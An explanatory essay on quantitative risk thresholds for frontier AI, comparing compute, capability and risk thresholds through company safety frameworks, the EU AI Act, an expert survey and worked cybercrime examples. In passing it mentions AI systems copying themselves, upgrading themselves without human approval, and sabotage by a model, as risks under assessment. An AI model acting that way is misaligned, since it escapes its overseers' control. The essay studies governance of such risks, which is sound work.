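# Quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI: deciding how much added risk is too much

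## What a risk threshold is

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how likely and how severe a harm may become before the people running an activity must make it safer or stop. Regulators have applied such limits to aircraft and nuclear plants for decades. They remain mostly a proposal for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from cybercrime, in which the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

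They leave X and Y unspecified. As an illustration, suppose X is $1 billion from a single attack, Y is 1 percentage point, the period is one year, and the chance of such an attack in the coming year is 10% without the new system. Before release, the developer gets specialists to estimate the chance with the system available. If they estimate 10.4%, the rule permits release. If they estimate 12%, the developer must first add enough safeguards, such as monitoring accounts more closely or limiting access to vetted customers, to bring the estimate down to 11% or less.

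The rule allows some large increases in risk. Thousands of small frauds committed with the system's help would not breach it, whatever their total damage, because no single one reaches $1 billion. Nor would a system that turned billion-dollar attacks into fifty-billion-dollar attacks without making them more frequent. Because the limit is set in percentage points, release could also multiply the chance by ten without breaching the rule if the chance had been 0.1% beforehand. A developer or regulator concerned about any of these outcomes needs an additional threshold or a differently written one.

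The rule also sets no direct limit on what the system can do. A model that is very good at hacking could satisfy the rule if very few criminals had access to it, and a mediocre one could break the rule if enough criminals did.

### The terms

Risk here means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast two international standards that define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects as well as bad ones, whereas the safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, counts only harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the safety guide priority for frontier AI, and Koessler and colleagues take their definition from it. Under this narrower definition, a system's benefits still matter, but they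 are considered earlier, when someone chooses how high the limit should be.

Strictly speaking, a risk threshold limits *estimated* risk. Nobody can directly measure the true probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack, so people estimate it from past data, models or expert judgment and compare the estimate with the limit. A dangerous system can therefore satisfy the threshold if the estimate is too low. The limit can also be stated in words alone. Koessler and colleagues' definition includes "Only proceed if risk is deemed low", though they add that regulators very rarely seem to write thresholds this way.

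A risk threshold is one type of risk acceptance criterion, a condition under which an organisation, such as a company or regulator, treats a risk as acceptable. Other criteria accept a risk if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, or if the people exposed to it have consented. These criteria can give different results. For example, a minute risk would fall within most thresholds even if the people exposed to it had refused it, but it would be unacceptable under a consent criterion. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice of criterion reflects an ethical view which organisations seldom state, and that thresholds tend to reflect a utilitarian one, since they concern outcomes and general welfare more than individual liberties.

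### Compute, capability and risk

Most of the thresholds now in use for AI measure something else and let it stand in for risk.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model receives extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this has "high impact capabilities". They then class it as a model with systemic risk, which brings heavier duties for its provider. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing, based on what the model can do, that it poses no systemic risk.

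A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which its developer must add safety measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the level "High" when it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then tighten security and add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. The framework is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it attaches no probability to that harm. "High" marks an ability that would significantly increase the danger, but OpenAI does not have to estimate the increase in percentage points.

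That makes a capability threshold quick to act on. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It based this on test results and expert assessments, and gave no estimate of how likely an attack had become.

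Compute and capability are only loosely connected to risk. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, warns that better algorithms may allow dangerous systems to emerge from less computation than people once thought necessary. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small, dangerous model while giving evaluators many large, harmless ones to test. Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk, because much depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well the rest of society has prepared.

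Koessler and colleagues give each threshold a job that suits what people can measure:

- **Compute is the first filter.** Developers can count training operations, and can forecast them early, before there is a model to test. The count is a good way to pick out models that deserve a closer look and some precautionary security, and a bad way to decide whether a risky release may go ahead.
- **Capability is the trigger.** Once a model exists, its developer can test it. The result is a better proxy for risk than compute and far easier to obtain than an estimate of risk itself, so crossing the line can set off extra safety measures, including fast ones such as a pause.
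- **Risk is the ideal test, and an immature one.** It measures the thing people actually care about. But Koessler and colleagues describe current risk estimates as "still highly unreliable", too much so to settle a decision.

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the compute threshold, so the model is flagged before training starts. Tests partway through training show that the model can carry out whole stages of a cyberattack unaided. This crosses a capability threshold, and the company has to add safeguards. Whether the safeguards are enough depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be with them in place. A risk threshold would settle that question if anyone could produce a reliable estimate of the risk.

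Experts broadly support both capability thresholds and risk thresholds for advanced AI. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that there should be capability thresholds averaged 1.13, compared with 1.07 for risk thresholds and 0.28 for compute thresholds. Respondents agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22), but the average was 0.00 on whether crossing one should lead to a strict rule, such as an automatic bar on release.

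The survey is weaker confirmation than it looks, though. Schuett co-wrote both papers, and the survey's definitions of "threshold", "risk threshold" and "capability threshold" all cite the earlier one, so respondents were giving their opinions in categories the proposal had already set. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that asking about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

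The survey also adds the red line, an ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. For example, a group of Western and Chinese scientists has proposed a ban on systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves without explicit human approval. A developer that crosses a capability threshold may continue once it has adequate safeguards, but no safeguard makes it acceptable to cross a red line. Schuett and colleagues caution that neither term has a universally accepted definition.

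### Why the words mislead

"Risk threshold" has no settled meaning either, and people apply it to nearly everything described above.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models' "risk level" from "low" to "critical" and allowed the company to deploy only those that scored "medium" or below with their safeguards in place. Koessler and colleagues report that OpenAI called these grades risk thresholds, though the document's closest phrase is "levels and thresholds for 'medium' through 'critical' risk". Despite the word "risk", the grades describe abilities. "Medium" in cybersecurity meant that a model made attackers' key tasks substantially more efficient, for instance by more than a twofold saving of time. Even the score for "post-mitigation risk" came from running the same tests again on the safeguarded model. The harm that might follow appears only in the column explaining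 OpenAI's choice of thresholds, and without probabilities. The 2025 version uses the term "capability thresholds" instead and drops "low" and "medium".

The boundaries between risk categories in the EU's AI Act are also not risk thresholds, although some legal scholars have called them that. The Act prohibits some practices outright and labels other systems high-risk. Koessler and colleagues reject the term "risk thresholds" for these boundaries because lawmakers did not define them by likelihood and severity. A system is classed as high-risk largely because of its intended use, and a general-purpose model can be classed as posing "systemic risk" because of the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

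Governments have used the term "risk threshold" just as loosely. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release from May 2024, announced that countries would develop "shared risk thresholds", including agreeing when model *capabilities* could pose severe risks. The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute published a post about a discussion of compute, capability and risk thresholds at the 2025 Paris summit, and titled it *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The paper that tries to distinguish the three kinds of threshold has the same title.

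One way to tell what kind of threshold something is is to ask what someone would have to measure to know it had been crossed. If they would count operations, it is a compute threshold. If they would measure performance on a set of hacking tasks, it is a capability threshold, even if a table lists it under "risk level". It is a risk threshold only if they would have to estimate the probability and severity of a harm.

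The loose usage is partly excusable, because a company that releases a model just below its capability threshold accepts whatever risk that model carries, whether or not anyone has calculated it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of company policies, therefore treats one developer's capability thresholds as implicit risk tolerances. It recommends that the developer state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, because the company will be operating with some maximum either way.

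### How the question reached AI policy

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and to explain how they arrived at those thresholds (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risk below the thresholds.

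The pledge was voluntary, and companies could define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people would use the model, or other relevant factors, as long as one could tell whether a threshold had been breached. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an August 2024 comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that every company policy it examined relied on capability thresholds.

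That choice fits poorly with the signatories' promise to go ahead only if they judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. Safeguards can bring a risk back below a risk threshold, but they usually can't bring a model back below a capability threshold, because the model can still do the dangerous thing behind its filters (unless the company grades the model with its safeguards switched on, as OpenAI did in 2023). So a company with only a capability threshold needs another standard for judging whether its safeguards are good enough. Koessler and colleagues, writing within weeks of the summit, found no company that appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The closest example they found was a 2018 Google principle that, where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only if the benefits substantially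 outweighed the risks. They count this as a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one".

They recommend that companies define risk thresholds now, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. Risk thresholds may also inform those decisions directly, but should not settle them until risk estimates become more reliable. Ideally, regulators would set the risk thresholds, because they have more legitimacy to do so than companies.

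## Why limit risk rather than capability

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are still useful, even if companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because they are "more principled". People worry about dangerous AI because of the harm it might do, and a model's capabilities are only one cause of that harm. The harm also depends on the number and skill of attackers, their access to the model, the model's safeguards and society's defences. A company that limits only capabilities will therefore sometimes hold back a model that would have done little harm, or release one that does a lot.

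In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capabilities as "sources of risks, not risks themselves". They want developers to build risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI ability leads to harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. A risk model uses test scores as one input and produces a likelihood and severity of harm. They argue that companies that stop at test scores often miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose, and what has to happen between the AI's answer and the harm.

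Koessler and colleagues expect this to make some capability thresholds too strict. Companies seem to set them by asking whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and pay less attention to how likely that harm is. It may be unlikely because criminals have no access to the model, or because their likely victims have improved their defences. A company can also be too lax, for instance by testing for the wrong ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite scoring poorly on general tests.

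### Two systems with the same test scores

Suppose a regulator allows a new AI system to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and two systems get identical scores on every hacking test. One developer publishes its system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download the system and run it unsupervised. The other keeps the weights private and sells access through an online service, where staff watch for misuse and close suspicious accounts.

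Ninety criminal groups use the open system, and its help gives each of them an extra 0.01-point chance per year of pulling off such an attack. Together they add about 0.9 points. Only 20 groups get useful help from the monitored service before they lose their accounts, so it adds about 0.2 points. (These figures are invented, and adding them up like this works only because they are so small.)

| Situation | Criminal groups helped | Added chance per group (points) | Added risk (points) | Within the cap of 0.5? |
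|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 90 | 0.01 | 0.9 | No |
| Monitored service | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Open weights, after software makers fix common flaws | 90 | 0.005 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Weaker model with open weights that runs on a cheap laptop | 300 | 0.002 | 0.6 | No |

The open system and the monitored one have the same abilities, so any capability threshold would either restrict both or allow both. A threshold that allowed the stronger systems would also allow the weaker laptop model, which exceeds the risk cap because so many more criminals can use it. Once software makers fix the flaws in their products, the open system falls within the cap without its developer changing anything.

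### What companies' frameworks already cover

This comparison is a little unfair to the companies, since many of them would not treat those two systems alike. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how its members' safety frameworks typically work in two stages. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer must then judge whether it is safe enough to release, or to train further, with its safeguards in place. This second stage considers factors that a capability threshold alone leaves out, such as how well the safeguards should work and how resilient society is. Meta, for example, considers whether it plans a closed deployment, a limited release or open weights.

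Several AI companies' safety policies call for reducing risk but set no numerical limit. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms", and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" the risks. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once the required safeguards were in place. If the company could not put them in place immediately, it would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime, but the policy did not define those levels.

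Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes closer. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This concerns the likelihood of a harm, so it is arguably a risk threshold expressed in words rather than numbers. But a developer could call an extra 0.2 percentage points insignificant, and another could say the same of 0.9, though less plausibly.

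Under a cap of 0.5, the developer of the open system would know that it had to remove at least 0.4 of its 0.9 points. Without a numerical cap, it can show that its safeguards reduce risk, but not that they reduce it enough. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when developers do not tie them to concrete scenarios of harm.

### Five claimed advantages

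Koessler and colleagues give five reasons for setting a limit on risk. Some support risk thresholds in particular, and others would support any limit that a company fixes in advance.

Their main argument is that risk thresholds could align companies' conduct with public concern, because they limit harm to people outside the company. Risk thresholds also use units that outsiders can debate. Many more voters could form a view on an extra one-in-200 yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack than could say whether "PhD level proficiency in biology", an example the Frontier Model Forum takes from Meta's framework, is too much for a chatbot.

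Still, a risk threshold matches public concern only if it limits the right harm at the right level. A company that capped losses from credit-card fraud at whatever level suited it would have a risk threshold, but no basis for claiming that it reflected public concern. Risk thresholds can also reintroduce proxies for harm. Koessler and colleagues allow severity to be defined by a potentially harmful event, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon, as well as by deaths or losses. The probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate, but limiting it again limits the harm only indirectly.

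A total can also hide who bears the risk, but thresholds can be set differently depending on who is exposed. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A regulator could similarly set a lower limit for the risk of attacks on hospitals than for attacks on online shops.

Risk thresholds can use the same unit for different dangers, which helps a company spend consistently on reducing them. Suppose a company's biology and cybersecurity teams each set a threshold by picking an ability that seemed alarming, and the biology threshold happens to allow 20 expected deaths a year while the cybersecurity threshold allows 0.2. If the company writes both limits in expected deaths, it can see this unintended hundredfold gap and move staff and money accordingly.

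However, Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from the estimates alone, without any thresholds. They could have conceded more, because equal thresholds don't guarantee sensible spending. If another $10 million would prevent two expected deaths when spent on biology but only a tenth of one when spent on cybersecurity, it should go to biology, even if both risks are already below their limits. Only the estimates give the company a reason to spend that money, because it already meets both thresholds.

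A common unit also has problems. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare domains or allocate resources, which is the use proposed here. A common unit is even harder to apply to extreme harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the safety arguments that developers make for their systems, observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. If so, multiplying it by even a negligible probability gives an infinite expected harm. A company that ranked dangers this way would spend its whole safety budget on those that might end in extinction, and could not rank a one-in-ten chance of extinction above a one-in-a-billion chance. It can avoid this problem by instead limiting the probability of harm above a stated size, such as a million deaths. But that rule treats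 a million deaths and human extinction as the same event, so the company would need a second, stricter limit for extinction.

Thresholds also make companies act on their risk estimates. Without them, a company can publish an estimate and still do what it had planned. Anthropic's current policy shows how this could happen. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which must assess the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, then decide what to do, with no numerical limit to compare the assessment against. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company can therefore signal that it views industry-wide risk as unacceptably high and still proceed.

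A risk threshold would at least force a response, though how strong a response depends on the rule attached to it. Koessler and colleagues give up some of this advantage because, for now, they want thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) supports quantified thresholds but adds that they are only meaningful if they connect to policies and procedures that people can act on.

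A capability threshold can also force a response as effectively as a risk threshold. Reviewing two and a half years of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the full set of stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. The company is judging its own policy here, but it did build the safeguards, and it didn't need to estimate the probability of an attack to do so.

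Koessler and colleagues also hope that thresholds will stop companies from deciding what level of risk is acceptable only after they have estimated a model's risk. A company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to judge the estimated risk acceptable. If it has already committed to a limit of 0.5 percentage points, it will find it harder to justify accepting 0.9.

That depends on the limit staying fixed. Anthropic's published changelog shows how much capability thresholds can change. In October 2024 the company stopped treating autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, as a trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had decided that the level of this ability it first considered did not need them. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in February, April and July 2026, and commented that the threshold "has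 proven difficult to operationalize". Some of these changes are surely honest corrections, but each time, people at the company set the threshold when they already knew roughly what their models could do.

A limit on harm would have held up better in the replication case. If self-copying had turned out to be less dangerous than people feared, the risk estimate would have fallen and the limit could have stayed the same. This seems to me the best of the five arguments, though it protects against only one kind of backsliding. A company that cannot move the limit may understate the risk instead, and a company that set its own limit can drop it altogether. Anthropic's earlier policy was worded in terms of risk. Williams and Freund record that it promised not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic still removed that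 language in February 2026, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

Limiting risk can also leave developers free to choose their safety measures, so they can find the cheapest way to stay under the limit and invent better ones. A regulator that instead lists required safeguards may lock in some that soon become obsolete. Anthropic's experience supports this concern. It once specified the controls that future models would need, and now calls that approach "overly rigid".

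But it escaped the rigidity by requiring a convincing argument instead of a list, without adopting a numerical risk threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment and mitigation may be very different from another's. A shared threshold would narrow that disagreement, but the regulator would have to examine every company's estimate case by case, which takes far more expertise than checking whether a company has installed a required filter.

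### The case for capability thresholds

Capability thresholds have a strong practical advantage because the developer can test the model directly. It can set the model hacking tasks before release, run them again after further training, and let outsiders with access repeat them. It can't run a similar test to learn how many criminals are planning attacks or how well hospitals have secured their computers. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know about capabilities and usage, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. A company can therefore collect most of the facts it needs to apply a capability threshold, but to apply a risk threshold it also has to guess at these threats and weak points or persuade a government to share what it knows.

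Capability thresholds also suit harms that have never happened, because developers who wait for a credible probability of an unprecedented attack might wait until after the attack. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) recalls the idea he and METR developed in 2023, in which a company would declare it unsafe to train a model with a certain level of capability unless certain safeguards were in place, and would then hurry to build them. The Frontier Model Forum's report defends this "if-then" structure because it gives developers a concrete trigger. They need not pay for expensive safeguards years too early, and they are less likely to lack them when the capability arrives.

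In its earlier brief, the Frontier Model Forum concludes that capability thresholds are an "effective compromise" between compute and risk thresholds, because they can inform decisions even when risk estimates are uncertain. The Forum represents the companies that would have to meet any stricter standard, so it can be expected to favor the thresholds they already use. It acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people will use a system after release, and that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm.

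Even the tendency towards strictness has some merit. If nobody knows how many attackers there are, a developer that assumes there are enough to justify safeguards will sometimes install safeguards it did not need. That is often a less serious mistake than leaving out safeguards it did need.

Capabilities are hard to measure in practice, however. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not good evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

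The same problem has appeared in AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It wrote in its public log of policy updates that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

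This weakens the claim that capability thresholds are easy to apply, but it does not help the case for risk thresholds much. If evaluators can't tell whether a model gives novices real help with a weapon, they can't reliably estimate how much more likely it makes an attack, because that estimate depends on the answer. They can at least express their doubt in a risk estimate. If they thought there was a 40% chance that the model added 0.9 points, and that otherwise it added nothing, they could report an average of 0.36 points. With a capability threshold, they have to say yes or no or, as Anthropic did with biology, add the safeguards without being sure.

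### Too many uses to count

A common objection to risk thresholds is that frontier AI, like electricity, has so many uses that no developer could foresee the consequences, let alone take responsibility for all of them. In its report, the Frontier Model Forum contrasts frontier AI with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use, and adds that the same biological abilities can speed up drug discovery and make weapons easier to build.

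Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but reply that the law has long dealt with a similar problem. People are not always liable for harm they cause, and courts have to decide which consequences count. Regulators could do the same for a risk threshold. At a minimum, they could ask whether the harm would have happened without the model. They might then include only direct effects, such as harm to users or attacks by criminals, and exclude others, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Koessler and colleagues think the case for holding the developer to a threshold is particularly good where a single event could do large-scale damage and no other company, such as one that built a product on the model, could be held accountable instead.

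I find this convincing as far as it goes, partly because capability thresholds need the same kind of selection. The frameworks of the Frontier Model Forum's members concentrate on a few dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and the members do not test for every ability that might hurt someone. The Forum justifies this narrow focus by looking for harms that are severe, credible, possibly sudden or irreversible, and more likely with the model than with existing tools.

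If the monitored service adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, that figure covers only one kind of event and leaves out other harms, such as small scams. A developer that advertised it as proof of general safety would be misusing it.

### Harms that resist numbers

Some harms are hard to measure even when everyone agrees that they should count. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human rights violations as examples, and note that even rough categories capture them poorly. The erosion of public trust is also hard to measure, because it builds up gradually across many uses and has no obvious unit.

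Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths, and developing metrics for discrimination, disinformation and societal disruption. They say companies and regulators should not neglect these other harms in the meantime. Better metrics would help with part of the problem. Researchers can count how often a hiring system rejects equally qualified applicants from different groups, and survey people about whether they trust the news.

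A threshold always permits some violations, which may be a bigger problem for rights than the difficulty of counting them. Someone who believes that people have a right not to suffer discrimination may deny that any rate of it is acceptable, and would not accept that lives saved elsewhere make up for it. A flat prohibition or a requirement of consent fits that view better. Koessler and colleagues leave room for both, since they do not argue that risk thresholds should be the only criteria for accepting a risk.

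None of this favours capability thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues judge poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal, including risks to fundamental rights. For example, a hiring system can discriminate without being especially capable. The practical worry is that a company that allocates its safety budget by expected deaths and dollars, as the argument for consistent spending recommends, may spend only what is left over on harms that have not been quantified.

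### How far "more principled" goes

The argument does establish that capability thresholds have to be justified in terms of risk, and not the reverse. A good explanation of why a developer drew its line at a certain level of skill in biology must eventually mention the harm that becomes likelier above that level. A regulator can explain a limit on the chance of mass death without mentioning test scores. So a company that has only capability thresholds still needs to explain why it set them where it did.

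Comparing risk estimates with a limit may not lead a company to better decisions. Suppose that specialists' estimates can be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. They might then estimate the added risk at anywhere from 0.18 to 4.5 percentage points for the open system and from 0.04 to 1 for the monitored service. Both ranges include the cap of 0.5, so the specialists could easily reject the safer system and approve the more dangerous one. A crude ban on publishing the weights of any model above a certain hacking score would block the open system and allow the monitored service, without any estimates of probability. But it would still block the open system after software makers had fixed the flaws that made it dangerous, and someone would have to assess the risk to see that the ban was no longer needed.

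The argument also gives no reason to prefer a cap of 0.5 to one of 0.1 or 2, so a regulator could accept every step of it and still set the limit far too high.

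## How a threshold is written, and what "added" risk is added to

Whether a cap of 0.5 percentage points is strict depends on what it covers. It would be very tight if it applied to the chance of any billion-dollar cyberattack in the next fifty years, but would hardly be a limit if it applied to the chance of one particular attack on one bank next Tuesday. Before a regulator can sensibly argue about the number, it has to say which harms count, where and over what period, and what it will compare the risk with.

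A regulator might write the cap in full like this:

> Releasing a model must add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the probability that, in the 12 months after release, criminals anywhere in the world cause at least $1 billion of damage in a single cyberattack.

If this probability is 2% without the model, the developer may release the model only when the estimate with it is 2.5% or lower. Changing almost any phrase in the threshold would change which models pass.

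### Which harms count

Koessler and colleagues advise regulators to choose the "type of risk" before setting its level. Regulators could define the type by the kind of harm (deaths, injuries or economic damage) and also by its cause, for instance by counting only deaths from biological attacks. A narrower type covers a smaller share of the overall risk, so its limit should be lower, other things equal.

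The American rule for rocket launches shows how much this matters. Regulators used to limit the risk from explosive debris, toxic releases and blast overpressure (the pressure wave of an explosion) to 30 in a million each. To simplify licensing, they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The old limits already allowed a total of 90 in a million, so the change from 30 to 100 raised the total allowed risk only slightly. The new rule is more lenient mainly because it doesn't limit how the total is divided among the dangers. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other dangers would have broken the old rule but satisfies the new one.

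Cybercrime divides up in the same way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the risk of several scenarios separately, such as phishing, data theft and ransomware attacks on small businesses. If a regulator capped the added risk in five such scenarios at 0.5 points each, one AI model could add up to 2.5 points in total.

Many regulators set one limit on any individual's risk of death and another on the risk that a single event kills a group of people. The individual limit alone would allow some serious risks of disaster. Suppose a model adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 80,000 people at random out of the world's 8 billion. Each person's yearly risk of death rises by only one in 100 million, which almost nobody would notice among their other risks.

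The limit also depends on the period it covers. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year, and a shorter period needs a lower limit because it covers less of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. If terrorists began such a project with a model's help and finished it three years later, the deaths would not count towards the 12-month limit. The regulator could instead count harm whenever it happens, as long as the attackers used the model in the first year, but this would require forecasting much further ahead.

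A cap that applies to each year separately has a different problem, which is that it lets added risk accumulate. A model that adds 0.5 percentage points a year for five years never exceeds the cap. But if the years are independent, the model raises the chance of at least one billion-dollar attack over those five years from 9.6% to 11.9%.

The territory a risk threshold covers is easier to define for a power plant than for a chatbot. The American limit on individual risk from nuclear power covers people within one mile of the plant, and the limit on risk to society covers the population within 50 miles. AI companies have customers all over the world who can attack computers anywhere, so Koessler and colleagues think the territory may need to be unrestricted. A country that counted only attacks within its borders could approve a model whose victims all lived abroad.

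### When a model counts as a cause

Lawyers use the "but-for" test to determine whether a harm would have happened without a particular cause. Under this test alone, AI developers would be responsible for too many harms. For example, an employee who sabotages a bank's computers might never have got the job without a chatbot's help on the application, but few people would blame the chatbot's developer for the sabotage. A threshold limited to direct effects, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, would exclude this harm.

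It can be unclear which attacks count toward a model's added risk. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to write a hacking tool and sells the tool to fifty other groups that have never used the model. If one developer counts the buyers' attacks and another doesn't, they could report very different figures for the same model.

Models with open weights raise a similar problem, because people can download one and train it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that such changes can weaken a model's protections, so a comparison made on the day of release does not show how much harm will follow. The regulator has to say whether harm from altered copies counts against the original developer. If it does, the developer has to estimate how other people will modify the model as well as how they will use it.

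### Three ways to write the limit

There are three common ways to combine likelihood and severity in a limit. In each, H is the amount of harm in a year, such as the dollars lost in the worst cyberattack.

- A cap on expected harm: E[H] ≤ L. E[H] is the average harm, which an assessor finds by multiplying each possible amount of harm by its probability and adding up the results. L is the limit, say $100 million a year.
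- A cap on the exceedance probability: P(H ≥ h) ≤ p. The left side is the probability that harm reaches or passes a chosen size h, and p is the highest probability allowed.
- A curve: P(H ≥ h) ≤ p(h), for every size h that the regulator cares about. The permitted probability p(h) falls as h grows, so larger disasters must be rarer.

To limit added risk instead of total risk, the regulator replaces the left side of the inequality with the difference the model makes. In the running example, the cap becomes P(H ≥ h with the model) − P(H ≥ h without it) ≤ p, where h is $1 billion and p is 0.5 percentage points.

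All three have users or advocates. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually estimating the risk from an AI system, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) likewise sorts systems into tiers by expected harm and specifies in advance which safeguards apply in each. Koessler and colleagues use an exceedance cap in their cybercrime example. They find that regulators in other industries who limit deaths usually set several pairs of likelihood and severity, which can be plotted on an F/N diagram with the number of deaths (N) on the horizontal axis and the frequency (F) on the vertical axis.

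The form of a threshold can determine whether a system passes. Suppose system A adds a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, and system B adds a 0.01% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. Both add an expected loss of $100 million a year.

| Limit on added risk | System A: 1% chance of $10 billion | System B: 0.01% chance of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most $100 million | Passes | Passes |
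| At most a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion or more | Fails | Passes |
| Curve: at most 1% for $10 billion, 0.01% for $100 billion, 0.0001% for $1 trillion | Passes | Fails |

System B ranks better under the exceedance cap because the cap counts only how often losses exceed $1 billion, not how large they are. Under the curve, system A ranks better because whoever set the curve chose to require that a loss ten times as large be a hundred times as rare.

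Curves of this kind have the formula p(h) = p₀ × (h₀/h)^a, where p₀ is the probability allowed for a loss of starting size h₀, and a is how steeply the allowed probability falls as the loss grows. The curve in the table has p₀ = 1%, h₀ = $10 billion and a = 2. With a gentler curve, where a = 1, a loss ten times as large must be only ten times as rare, and both systems would just pass.

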